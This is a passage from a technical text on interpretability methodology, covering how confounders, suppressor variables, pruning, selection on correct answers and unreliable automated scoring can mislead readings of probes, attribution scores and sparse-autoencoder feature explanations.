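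### Paraphrase and transfer

Crossing controls for confounders the researcher has thought of. Paraphrases and new datasets can reveal others. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested truth probes on statements reworded to keep the same meaning, and concluded that the probes depend on the statements' superficial resemblance to familiar text.

When Wang, Wei and colleagues applied their harmfulness probes to two new collections of harmful requests, the probes classified between 0% and 43% of them as harmful. The collections contain no harmless requests, so part of the drop may come from a classification threshold that doesn't suit the new data. The AUROC on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests would show whether the probes still rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

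Transfer to a new dataset is weak evidence if both datasets have the same confounder. For example, two sets of benchmark questions may share a layout, and two sets of worked solutions may both use "let's" often. It helps to choose a second dataset in which the suspected confounder is absent or reversed, and to write down in advance what each explanation predicts.

The features, weights and thresholds should also stay fixed. Jayabahu had Llama 3.1 8B play the secret-bit game with different system prompts and measured how well probes could read the true bit when the model spoke to a rival. For one prompt, a probe retrained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.080 on the conversations with the rival, while a probe trained earlier on another prompt had 0.986. Both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies. Someone who retrained the probe for every prompt might conclude that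 the model's representation of the truth had changed, when most of the difference came from the probe.

Passing several such tests doesn't rule out a confounder that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses replies to "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on the formatting test and two others. In those two, von Klinski and colleagues set truth against how likely an answer was and against a character's private beliefs. But when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, the probe's AUROC was 0.171. The researchers infer that it tracks something else they have not yet identified.

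## Confounding and selection in attribution scores

Comparing two sets of text does not establish whether the model uses a feature to produce its answer. Attribution scores address that question more directly, and one calculation can score thousands of features. But the scores depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook in a heatmap or diagram, and researchers usually calculate them for prompts they chose.

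### Scoring the inputs

Let $f(x)$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a word, and let $x_j$ be one of the inputs. A simple and common score multiplies the input by the gradient:

$$A_j = x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

This takes the slope of the output at the current input and extends it in a straight line to zero. It therefore estimates how far the output would fall if one set $x_j$ to zero and left the other inputs alone. The estimate is exact when the output is linear in $x_j$, but it can fail badly when the output levels off. Take $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$. The slope there is zero, so the score is zero, although setting $x$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. (In a language model each token enters as a vector, so researchers calculate the score for every entry and add up the results.)

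Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$, often all zeros, to the actual input:

$$A_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores of all the inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. But dividing up the output this way is different from measuring what each input does by itself. If $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero lowers the output by 1, but integrated gradients gives each input 0.5. Gradient times input gives each input 1, which is the correct effect of each removal, but the scores then add up to twice the output.

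Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output value as the total relevance and passes it back one layer at a time. In the variant called LRP-ε, neuron $i$ receives a share of the relevance of each neuron $k$ in the next layer, in proportion to what it contributed to $k$:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\epsilon_k + \sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{ik}$ is its weight on neuron $k$, and $\epsilon_k$ is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. LRP-ε also divides up the output, so a high relevance need not match the effect of changing the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that LRP-ε reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks without constant terms. For a linear model with weights $w_j$, a zero baseline and no constant term, all three methods give $w_j x_j$.

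Attribution methods often disagree in more complicated models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution score is meaningful only relative to its assumptions, including the baseline. With integrated gradients, for instance, an input that equals its baseline always scores zero, however much the model depends on it.

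### Importance without information

Even in a linear model, where the methods agree, an input can get a high score without carrying any information about the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, which the journal NeuroImage published in 2014, explained how this happens in brain recordings. Suppose one channel records a signal $s$ mixed with a distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat, and another channel records only the heartbeat:

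$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The best weights are 1 and −1, since subtracting the heartbeat recovers the signal exactly. The weights are equal in size, but $x_2$ alone is useless for predicting $s$. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor because the model uses it to suppress irrelevant variation in another input.

The scores for single examples are even more misleading. If $s$ is 1 and $d$ is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and their scores are 4 and −3. If $s$ is still 1 but $d$ is −3, the inputs are −2 and −3, and the scores are −2 and 3. Only the heartbeat has changed, but the heartbeat channel now looks like the only evidence that the signal is present.

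A suppressor can also get the largest weight. In a second example from the same paper, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The uninformative channel's correlation with the label is 0.04, which is sampling noise, but including this channel raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that many attribution methods produce for a similar problem. Gradients, integrated gradients and most of the others gave the suppressor a nonzero score. So did two common checks, which remove or shuffle an input and measure how much accuracy falls. In the heartbeat example, setting $x_2$ to zero leaves $s + d$ as the output, so the removal check would also score $x_2$ as important.

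One remedy from the original paper is to calculate the covariance of each input with the model's output. If the signal and the heartbeat are independent, this gives $x_2$ a score of exactly zero. (*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a way to reduce false-positive scores in non-linear models.) But Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that looking at inputs one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. If the target is 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coin tosses comes up heads, neither toss is correlated with the target, though together they determine it.

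### Is a suppressor's score an error?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that an attribution method should give importance only to inputs that have a statistical association with the target. Otherwise, people will draw false conclusions from it. An auditor might find that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex and conclude that it discriminates, when it was actually subtracting the influence of sex from another input. The researchers also question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor. In the heartbeat example, the output doesn't vary with the heartbeat as long as both channels record it.

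However, changing $x_2$ alone does change the output, so a score of zero would misdescribe the calculation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right score depends on its purpose. They studied Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that input becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones. The observational version fills them in with values that tend to occur with the known ones.

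Changing the inputs with the highest interventional scores lowered loan applicants' predicted risk of default much more than changing those with the highest observational scores. But in a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, observational scores identified more of the 40. Observational scores can also be nonzero for inputs that the model never receives. One model of mortality did not include body mass index, but body mass index still got a score because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs.

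Being "true to the data" in this sense doesn't remove suppressors. Suppose $s$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and $d$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. When $s$ is 1 and $d$ is 3, the observational scores are 0.71 for $x_1$ and 0.29 for $x_2$. The heartbeat gets a positive score because knowing it as well as $x_1$ helps to work out the signal. Martin and Haufe explain this with a blood glucose test in which 100 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast raises the reading by 40 units, as much as diabetes does. Of two patients with the same high reading, the one who ate more is less likely to have diabetes, so ordinary Shapley values make a big breakfast look like evidence of health. The glucose reading is a collider, since breakfast and diabetes both affect it.

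It is not clear how often suppressors get high scores in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, added artificial signals to recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain. Electrodes without a signal sometimes got large weights when the signals elsewhere were weak, but rarely ranked in the top ten. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives. The experiment varied the strength and spread of the signal but not the correlation of noise across electrodes, which suppression depends on.

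The distinction Chen and colleagues draw seems the more useful for features inside a network. Suppose one latent responds to both deception and informal style, and a later layer subtracts the activation of a separate latent for informal style. The style latent contributes to the output, so a high score for it is correct. But it would be a mistake to call it a deception feature because it contributes to the answer "deceptive".

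### What a watermark's score depends on

In a well-known 2019 case, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier of horses and cars, and LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark. Because the watermark was more common in one class, this looked like proof that LRP could reveal what a model had learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a watermark would get a high score even if it were equally common in both classes.

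They used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained small image classifiers in three settings. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each had one, so it contained no information about the class. In the third setting, no training picture had a watermark. The confounded models learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on test pictures watermarked in the same proportions as the training pictures, and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

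The researchers then applied five attribution methods to every test picture, both with and without the watermark. They divided the average score of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, however the model had been trained. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratio (R²) that each factor explains.

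| Attribution method | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training | All three training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 15% |

The scores are therefore very weak evidence about whether the watermark was related to the class. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect salience, meaning how much the watermark stands out in the picture. A simple edge-detection filter, which has no access to the model, also highlighted the watermark.

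This result comes partly from the attribution formulas. When the researchers inverted the encoding, so that bright pixels had low values, the models were just as accurate. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less than its share of importance, as did integrated gradients in two of the three settings. These methods multiply by the input value or by its distance from a baseline of zero, so a bright pixel scores low when white is encoded as zero. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, probably because of its sharp edges.

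The 3% figure somewhat understates the influence of training because it is a share of all the variation, most of which comes from adding the watermark. For confounded and balanced models, the watermark's presence explains 61% to 70% of the variation, so the training setting accounts for about 5% to 10% of the remaining variation. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance in the confounded models.

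The highest scores came from models that had never seen a watermark in training, and so had not learned either to use it or to ignore it. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on ordinary pictures to 0.87 when half of the pictures had a watermark, so the scores may partly reflect a real effect on the output. One could check this by adding the watermark to pictures, measuring how much each model's output changes, and comparing that change with the scores.

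The researchers also took the absolute value of every score, which removes some useful information. A confounded model should treat the watermark as evidence for "dog". A balanced model might have positive scores on some of the watermark's pixels and negative ones on others, which would cancel out, but absolute values make the two look alike. The study also used only small image networks and default settings. Words don't have brightness or edges, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. The nearest equivalent might be tokens with massive activations, since multiplying by a huge activation can also produce a large score. (Adebayo and colleagues proposed a related test, which checks whether an attribution map changes when one randomises the network's weights.)

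### Scoring internal features

The same formulas work for an SAE latent if we replace the input with the latent's activation $a$. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their output measure $m$ was the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". To measure a latent's effect, one patches its activation from the other prompt into a run on the "clean" one:

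$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The "do" marks an intervention. Measuring this requires a separate run for each latent, so researchers use the gradient to approximate all the effects at once:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

When there is only one prompt, they compare the latent's activation with zero instead. The estimated fall in $m$ from removing the latent is then its activation times the gradient, $a\,\partial m/\partial a$.

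This approximation can also overestimate an effect. Suppose a latent has activation $a = 3$ and affects the output only above a threshold, so that $m = \max(a - 2, 0)$. The slope at $a = 3$ is 1, so the estimated fall in $m$ is 3, but removing the latent lowers $m$ only from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope from 0 to 3, which is 1/3, and multiplies it by the activation, giving the correct fall of 1. Marks and colleagues found that the simple approximation was accurate for most SAE latents but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten points, which takes more computation.

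### What an attribution graph leaves out

In an attribution graph, the nodes are the features with the largest scores, and the arrows show their estimated effects on one another and on the output. Marks and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error as nodes. A graph without these nodes would attribute the whole output to labelled features even if much of it came from activity that the SAE did not capture.

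For choosing the right verb form, their graphs with about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B reproduced most of the model's performance on held-out prompts. With neurons, reproducing half of it took about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively. But each error node is a whole vector, which can contain far more information than one latent or neuron. When the researchers removed the error nodes from the residual stream (the main vector that the layers revise), performance fell sharply.

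The graphs people read are even smaller. The researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, few enough to label by hand. Each graph accounted for 21% of the gap between the full model and a model with every node set to its average. The graphs may correctly describe one way the model chooses the right verb, but they are far from a full account.

Pruning removes small effects even when they add up to a lot. Suppose one feature contributes 0.5 to an output and 1,000 others contribute 0.001 each. A threshold of 0.01 keeps the one large feature and removes two thirds of the total. Some methods, including one option in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), instead keep a fixed share of the total at each layer. This avoids the problem within a layer, but losses accumulate from layer to layer. If a method keeps 80% at each of five steps, and the losses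 are independent, only about a third of the total ($0.8^5$) follows an unbroken path to the output.

Even after pruning, the graphs can be too large to read. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in an image generator, and its pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes for features in the image stream and 493 for features in the text stream. Someone who wants to explain such a graph in a few sentences has to select again from the remaining nodes.

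Another kind of pruning searches for a small graph of components that gives the right answer when all other components are switched off. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that such graphs often reached nearly 100% accuracy on tasks where the full model did much worse. The search had found components that could solve the task together, but the model may not solve it that way. To address this, the paper uses adversarial sampling, which varies the components outside the graph during the search in whatever way does the most damage. The researchers expect the problem to affect much of the earlier work that selects subnetworks by switching components off. Ranking components by their estimated effects should be less vulnerable, because it doesn't optimise the selected set for accuracy.

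Researchers also choose which graphs to publish. Suppose a model produces a readable graph on one prompt in ten. Someone who tries 30 prompts has a 96% chance of finding at least one such graph, and readers who see only that graph can't tell how unusual it is. Researchers could help by also publishing a random sample of the graphs, or at least the number of prompts they tried.

### Studying only the correct answers

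People who want to explain how a model does something usually start with prompts on which it succeeds. This can create a relationship between mechanisms that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a model has two independent mechanisms for answering a question, A and B. Each is active on half of the prompts, and either is enough for a correct answer. In 400 prompts we would expect:

| | B active | B inactive |
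|---|---|---|
| A active | 100 correct | 100 correct |
| A inactive | 100 correct | 100 wrong |

Over all 400 prompts, A is active half the time whether or not B is, so the correlation between them is 0. Among the 300 prompts answered correctly, A is active on all 100 where B is inactive and on 100 of the 200 where B is active, which gives a correlation of −0.5. A researcher who looks only at correct answers might well conclude that A is a backup that the model switches on when B fails, although neither mechanism influences the other.

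Correctness plays the same role here as the glucose reading in the diabetes example, because A and B both affect it. The distortion gets weaker if the model can also be right for other reasons, but it doesn't disappear. If the model guesses correctly on 20 of the 100 prompts where both mechanisms are inactive, then among the prompts it answers correctly, A is active on 83% of those without B (100 of 120) and 50% of those with B.

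The same selection can make an irrelevant feature look essential. A latent that responds to question marks may be active on every correctly answered question and appear in every graph. If it is equally active on the failed questions, its presence doesn't explain why the model succeeded. (Measuring effects instead of activations has a different problem in this example: when A and B are both active, removing either one changes nothing.)

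### Checking an attribution

Researchers can correct for this kind of selection directly by including the failed prompts. In the example, the 100 wrong answers are enough to show that A and B are independent. Researchers can also keep all the prompts and measure the log-probability of the correct answer instead of sorting answers into right and wrong.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compares attribution graphs for models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected graphs than unfaithful ones. However, the questions a model gets wrong may also be harder or longer, and this could explain the difference in the graphs, so such a comparison should match the prompts for difficulty and length.

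One can test whether a score reflects a learned association or just a conspicuous input by swapping the association. In the watermark study, this would mean training another model with the watermark on 80% of the cats and 20% of the dogs. The watermark looks the same in both cases, but its score for "dog" should change from positive to negative. If it doesn't, the score doesn't reflect what the model learned about the watermark. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) uses a similar idea, altering the data so that a model has to use a known feature to be accurate.

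With language models, swapping the association in the test prompts is often easier. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which gender perfectly predicted whether the person was a professor or a nurse. On such data, latents for "she" and for hospital work could both contribute to the answer "nurse". Biographies of male nurses and female professors would separate them. A person then read the latents with the largest attributions and picked out those unrelated to the profession. Ablating these improved the classifier's performance on new data, which is good evidence that attribution can find features worth examining, though a person still has to interpret them.

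The approximation needs to be compared with measured interventions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful attribution as one that predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance. It also requires the model's training to have covered the altered states. Replacing a word with a vector of zeros can fail this requirement, because the model may never have received such an input during training.

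For a graph with thousands of candidate features, a reasonable test would measure the effects of the 50 highest-scoring features and 50 picked at random from the rest. Testing only the top 50 would exaggerate the error because of the winner's curse, and it would miss features whose effects the gradient underestimates. The researcher should compare each measured effect with its estimate in both direction and size, since the estimates can rank features correctly and still be three times too large.

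Even a perfect match would not rule out a suppressor, because removing a suppressor does change the output. It therefore helps to check separately whether the feature's activation varies with the concept in its label. A feature with a clear effect but no such association may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with another feature, as in the coin-toss example. Researchers can try to distinguish these cases by holding the other feature fixed and seeing whether the association appears, but it may also appear for a suppressor, just as breakfast predicts diabetes once the glucose reading is known. Telling the two cases apart then requires knowing how the two features arise, which attribution scores alone cannot show.

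## Automated scores for feature explanations

Checking by hand whether each latent's activation varies with the concept in its label would take more than 270 hours for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, at one minute per latent. Researchers therefore leave most of this work to language models. One model, the explainer, writes an explanation from passages that activate a latent. Another, the scorer, uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active in new passages, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are. Papers often cite the average score of a few hundred latents as evidence that one kind of SAE is more interpretable than another.

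### Four ways to score an explanation

- Simulation: the scorer predicts the activation $\hat a_t$ of every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation with the real activations $a_t$, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing.

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

- Detection: the scorer decides for each passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it. The score is the accuracy or the AUROC, and guessing gives 0.5.
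- Fuzzing: the scorer reads passages in which some tokens are marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In some passages the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature, and in others they are on the wrong ones.
- Purity: a language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept (0, 1 or 2). Researchers drop the unclear 1s, sort the rest by activation, and calculate the average precision. If the passages ranked first, second and fourth express the concept and no others do, this is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.92.

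An explanation can do well on one score and badly on another. For a feature that responds to the word "hereby", the explanation "legal documents" may be enough for a scorer to detect the right passages, but it doesn't specify which tokens activate the feature, so its fuzzing score will be low.

### Easy and difficult comparison texts

Detection needs passages on which the feature is inactive, and researchers usually pick these at random. Suppose a feature responds to the names of chess openings. One explainer labels it "games and sports", and a more careful one labels it "names of chess openings". A scorer tests both labels on 100 activating passages, 100 random inactive passages, and 100 inactive passages about chess players, football and card games. The last two columns give balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages accepted and the share of inactive passages rejected.

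| Explanation | Activating passages accepted | Random ones accepted | Related ones accepted | Score with random passages | Score with related passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games and sports | 95 | 3 | 90 | 0.960 | 0.525 |
| Names of chess openings | 95 | 0 | 8 | 0.975 | 0.935 |

The vague explanation scores nearly as high as the precise one on random passages, because few of them are about games, but it does barely better than guessing on related passages. Its 3% error on random passages still matters if the feature is rare, because most passages that fit the explanation will then be false positives.

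Vague explanations often fit many features at once. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) discusses a set of annotations in which 101 features share the explanation "plural nouns". The paper suggests dividing a detection score by the number of features with the same explanation. That seems too harsh, since a feature may really respond to all plural nouns, and the penalty would grow with the size of the dictionary. The paper's better proposal is to find, for each feature, the other features that activate on the most similar texts, and check whether the scorer can use the explanation to tell the feature's texts from theirs. Delisle and Tan similarly tested explanations against random texts and against texts that don't activate the latent being explained but do activate one with a similar decoder direction.

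The choice of inactive passages can also change which of two explanations scores higher. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction. Explanations based on these texts were narrow. A scorer using them accepted 38% of the held-out passages that activated the latent, compared with 71% for explanations based on ordinary text, though it also rejected inactive passages more reliably. To take invented error rates, suppose the broad explanations wrongly accept 5% of random inactive passages and 40% of related ones, and the narrow explanations 1% and 5%. The broad explanations then have higher balanced accuracy on random passages (0.83 to 0.69) but slightly lower on related ones (0.66 to 0.67).

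But related passages can be too difficult. If a researcher takes them from just below the feature's activation threshold, even a correct explanation will fail. It's therefore best to report the score for each kind of passage separately.

### High scores without the explanation

The way researchers build test items can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations and scores for SAE latents. For 500 latents from GPT-2 small, activating passages had an average of 1.9 marked tokens and inactive passages had 3.6, because the software used different rules to mark the two kinds of passage.

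Chen then wrote a rule that ignores the text and the explanation and just counts the marks. Given the number of marks on the inactive passages, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the explanations reached 0.838. After looking at the data, Chen found a version that didn't need this number, and it reached 0.905. This version did almost as well on 500 new latents (0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models), but a test on 27 runs from a Gemma model was inconclusive.

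Simulation had a similar weakness. Neuronpedia cuts its stored passages so that the strongest activation is usually on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732.

The language models don't seem to have used the marks, since Llama's score stayed about the same when Chen removed the difference in marking. Chen also found no clear evidence that the position of the strongest activation changed how features rank. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence that an explanation is good if a rule that ignores the explanation can reach 0.97.

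A more informative comparison is to give the scorer another feature's explanation and repeat the test on the same passages. If the score is 0.80 with the right explanation and 0.70 with the wrong one, only 0.10 depends on what the explanation contains. Chen did this for 49 latents, using passages cut at random positions and a commercial model called Jev as the scorer. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The correlation of 0.331 is much better evidence for the explanations than the higher figure of 0.732, because it almost disappears when the explanations are swapped.

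De Schamphelaere and colleagues also used another feature's explanation as a baseline. A randomly chosen explanation is easy to beat because it is usually about a different subject. On our chess latent, "games and sports" would easily outscore an explanation about cooking. The explanation of a similar latent, perhaps one for chess players, would be a harder test.

### The same feature scored twice

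Scores can also change a lot while the feature stays the same. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 latents in most experiments. They varied one part of the pipeline at a time:

- the corpus: the Pile, another collection of web text called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code
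- the draw: five random selections of ten passages from each latent's 100 strongest
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original explanation and three paraphrases

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The researchers then calculated the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

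An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time, and values below 0.5 usually count as poor. Estimates can be slightly negative when the true value is near zero. The table gives Pythia's value first and Apertus's second.

| What varies | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
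| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing made little difference to simulation and detection scores, but fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed. The draw mattered most for simulation and purity. For one Pythia latent, all five draws produced nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Comparing only the explanations would have made the result look stable.

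Some of the low values probably come from the small tests. Detection used ten activating and ten inactive passages, so changing one verdict moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of the scores across latents in the draw experiment. When features differ so little, even a modest error produces a low ICC. The paper describes simulation as predicting every token, but the prompt it prints is a request for one number per passage, so each correlation may be computed from very few numbers.

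### What an average conceals

An average score over 240 latents can be useful even when their ranking isn't, because errors in individual scores largely cancel. Suppose one latent scores 0.9 in the first draw and 0.3 in the second, while another does the reverse. The average is 0.6 both times, but the ranking flips. Detection in Pythia showed a similar pattern, with the average staying between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws although the ICC was only 0.18.

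Van der Ben and colleagues also compared lists of the ten highest-scoring latents. Two lists of ten chosen at random from Pythia's 239 latents would share 0.4 latents on average. For simulation scores, the overlap between draws was 0.82 times the chance level in Pythia and 0.97 times in Apertus, so picking the "ten most interpretable latents" from one such draw is almost the same as picking at random. For detection scores, Pythia's top-ten lists shared about nine latents after paraphrasing.

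The average simulation score was unstable across the five draws. It was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 in Apertus. If each latent's passages had been drawn independently, the averages should have varied by only about 0.02. The averages also rose and fell together in the two models, which suggests that something in each draw was common to all latents. Perhaps the same random seed picked passages of the same rank for every latent. By a rough calculation from the reported means and standard deviations, removing this common shift would raise Pythia's ICC only to about 0.1, so the individual scores would still be unreliable.

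The shift matters for the paper's main conclusion, that the pipeline affects scores more than the type of SAE does. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance and SAE architecture for less than 7% according to the text, but 50% and 2% according to the detailed results in the appendix. Much of the draw's share seems to be the common shift, which would cancel if a researcher scored two SAEs on the same draw. Scores from papers that used different draws would still differ by the shift, so the warning about comparing scores across papers applies.

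Architecture's small share also doesn't show that the scores can't distinguish SAEs, because the three architectures tested may be similarly interpretable. The largest difference in Pythia was in simulation, where the standard SAE averaged 0.756 and the Matryoshka SAE (which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes) averaged 0.602, a Cohen's d of 0.44. With roughly 250 latents per SAE, this difference is too large to attribute to the choice of latents, but the same two SAEs scored almost equally on fuzzing.

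### Differences between corpora can be real

A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret than one across draws. A feature may respond to one thing in encyclopaedia articles and another in computer code, and its explanation and score should then differ. For example, the explainer generated an explanation about bacterial species for one Pythia latent from Pile text, and one about computer viruses from code. The simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79, so both explanations may describe parts of a broader feature for infection.

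Such specialisation is a less convincing explanation for differences between the Pile and C4, because both contain general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues report that the top-ten lists for simulation overlapped less than expected by chance even between these two corpora. Drawing repeated samples from each corpus would show how much of the difference is sampling error.

The corpus also determines which features get a score. Of 258 Pythia latents that activated in the Pile sample, only 143 had ten activating passages. A study that requires ten passages leaves out the rarer latents, so its average score covers only the more common ones.

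### Repeated draws and other scorers

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring features on several draws before interpreting the results. They suggest an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between top lists of at least twice the chance level. Averaging over draws also makes the scores more reliable. If one draw has an ICC of $\rho$ and the errors are independent, the average of $k$ draws has a reliability of

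$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For detection in Pythia, where $\rho$ is 0.18, reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws. For simulation, where the estimate is below zero, averaging is unlikely to help unless the researcher first fixes the test, for instance by using many more passages.

Running the scorer again on the same passages measures how much its answers vary by chance. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did this and also drew a new test set. If the score changes only with new passages, the researcher needs a larger test set. If it changes on the same passages, several runs of the scorer would help.

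Using a different model as scorer can reveal whether an explanation works only for the model that wrote it. Delisle and Tan had Qwen and Mistral each test the other's explanations. Van der Ben and colleagues kept one scorer throughout, so their results don't show how much the choice of scorer matters. In a small experiment, they changed the model that wrote the paraphrases from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o-mini, and the ICCs for simulation and detection stayed around 0.8 or higher.

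### When people check the scores

A low score can mean that the explainer missed a pattern or that the feature has none. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps experts tell these cases apart, and tests it on 16,384 latents from Gemma-2-9B. For each latent, the experts could see 20 activating passages from across the activation range, explanations from three language models, and three scores for each explanation. They sorted latents into five categories: those that were well explained; those that were noisy, with no coherent pattern in their examples; those where the explainers missed a pattern in the form of the words; those where the explainers missed a pattern in the context; and those that divided a single concept arbitrarily with another latent.

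An example of the last category is a latent that responds to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which activates a separate latent. Each latent has an accurate explanation, so scoring them one at a time doesn't reveal the problem.

Three experts spent about two hours each with the tool, and a classifier extended their labels to the remaining latents. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 latents that one of the researchers had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' sessions identified 67% to 87% of the noisy latents. A baseline that used fixed thresholds instead of human judgment identified 10% of them and labelled 58% of them as well explained.

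This is a reason not to rely on scores alone, but the baseline was lenient because its default threshold for a good explanation was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that guessing gives on each of the three scores. A stricter threshold would probably have passed fewer noisy latents, though it might also have rejected some good explanations. The paper also acknowledges that the reference labels reflect one researcher's view of the categories.

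The study used a classifier to extend the experts' labels automatically, but this worked badly. Agreement with the reference set was measured by macro-F1, the average across categories of a score that combines precision and recall. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The estimated share of well-explained latents ranged from 45% to 51% across the experts' sessions, and nearly as many latents were noisy, but these estimates depend mostly on the classifier's labels.

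The explanations can also influence the people who check them. One expert read the phrases that the explainers had in common before looking at the passages. For one latent, the common phrase was "missing". The expert found few matches and rejected the explanation, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two other latents. The two experts who looked at the passages first did not have this problem.

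### Repeatable but wrong

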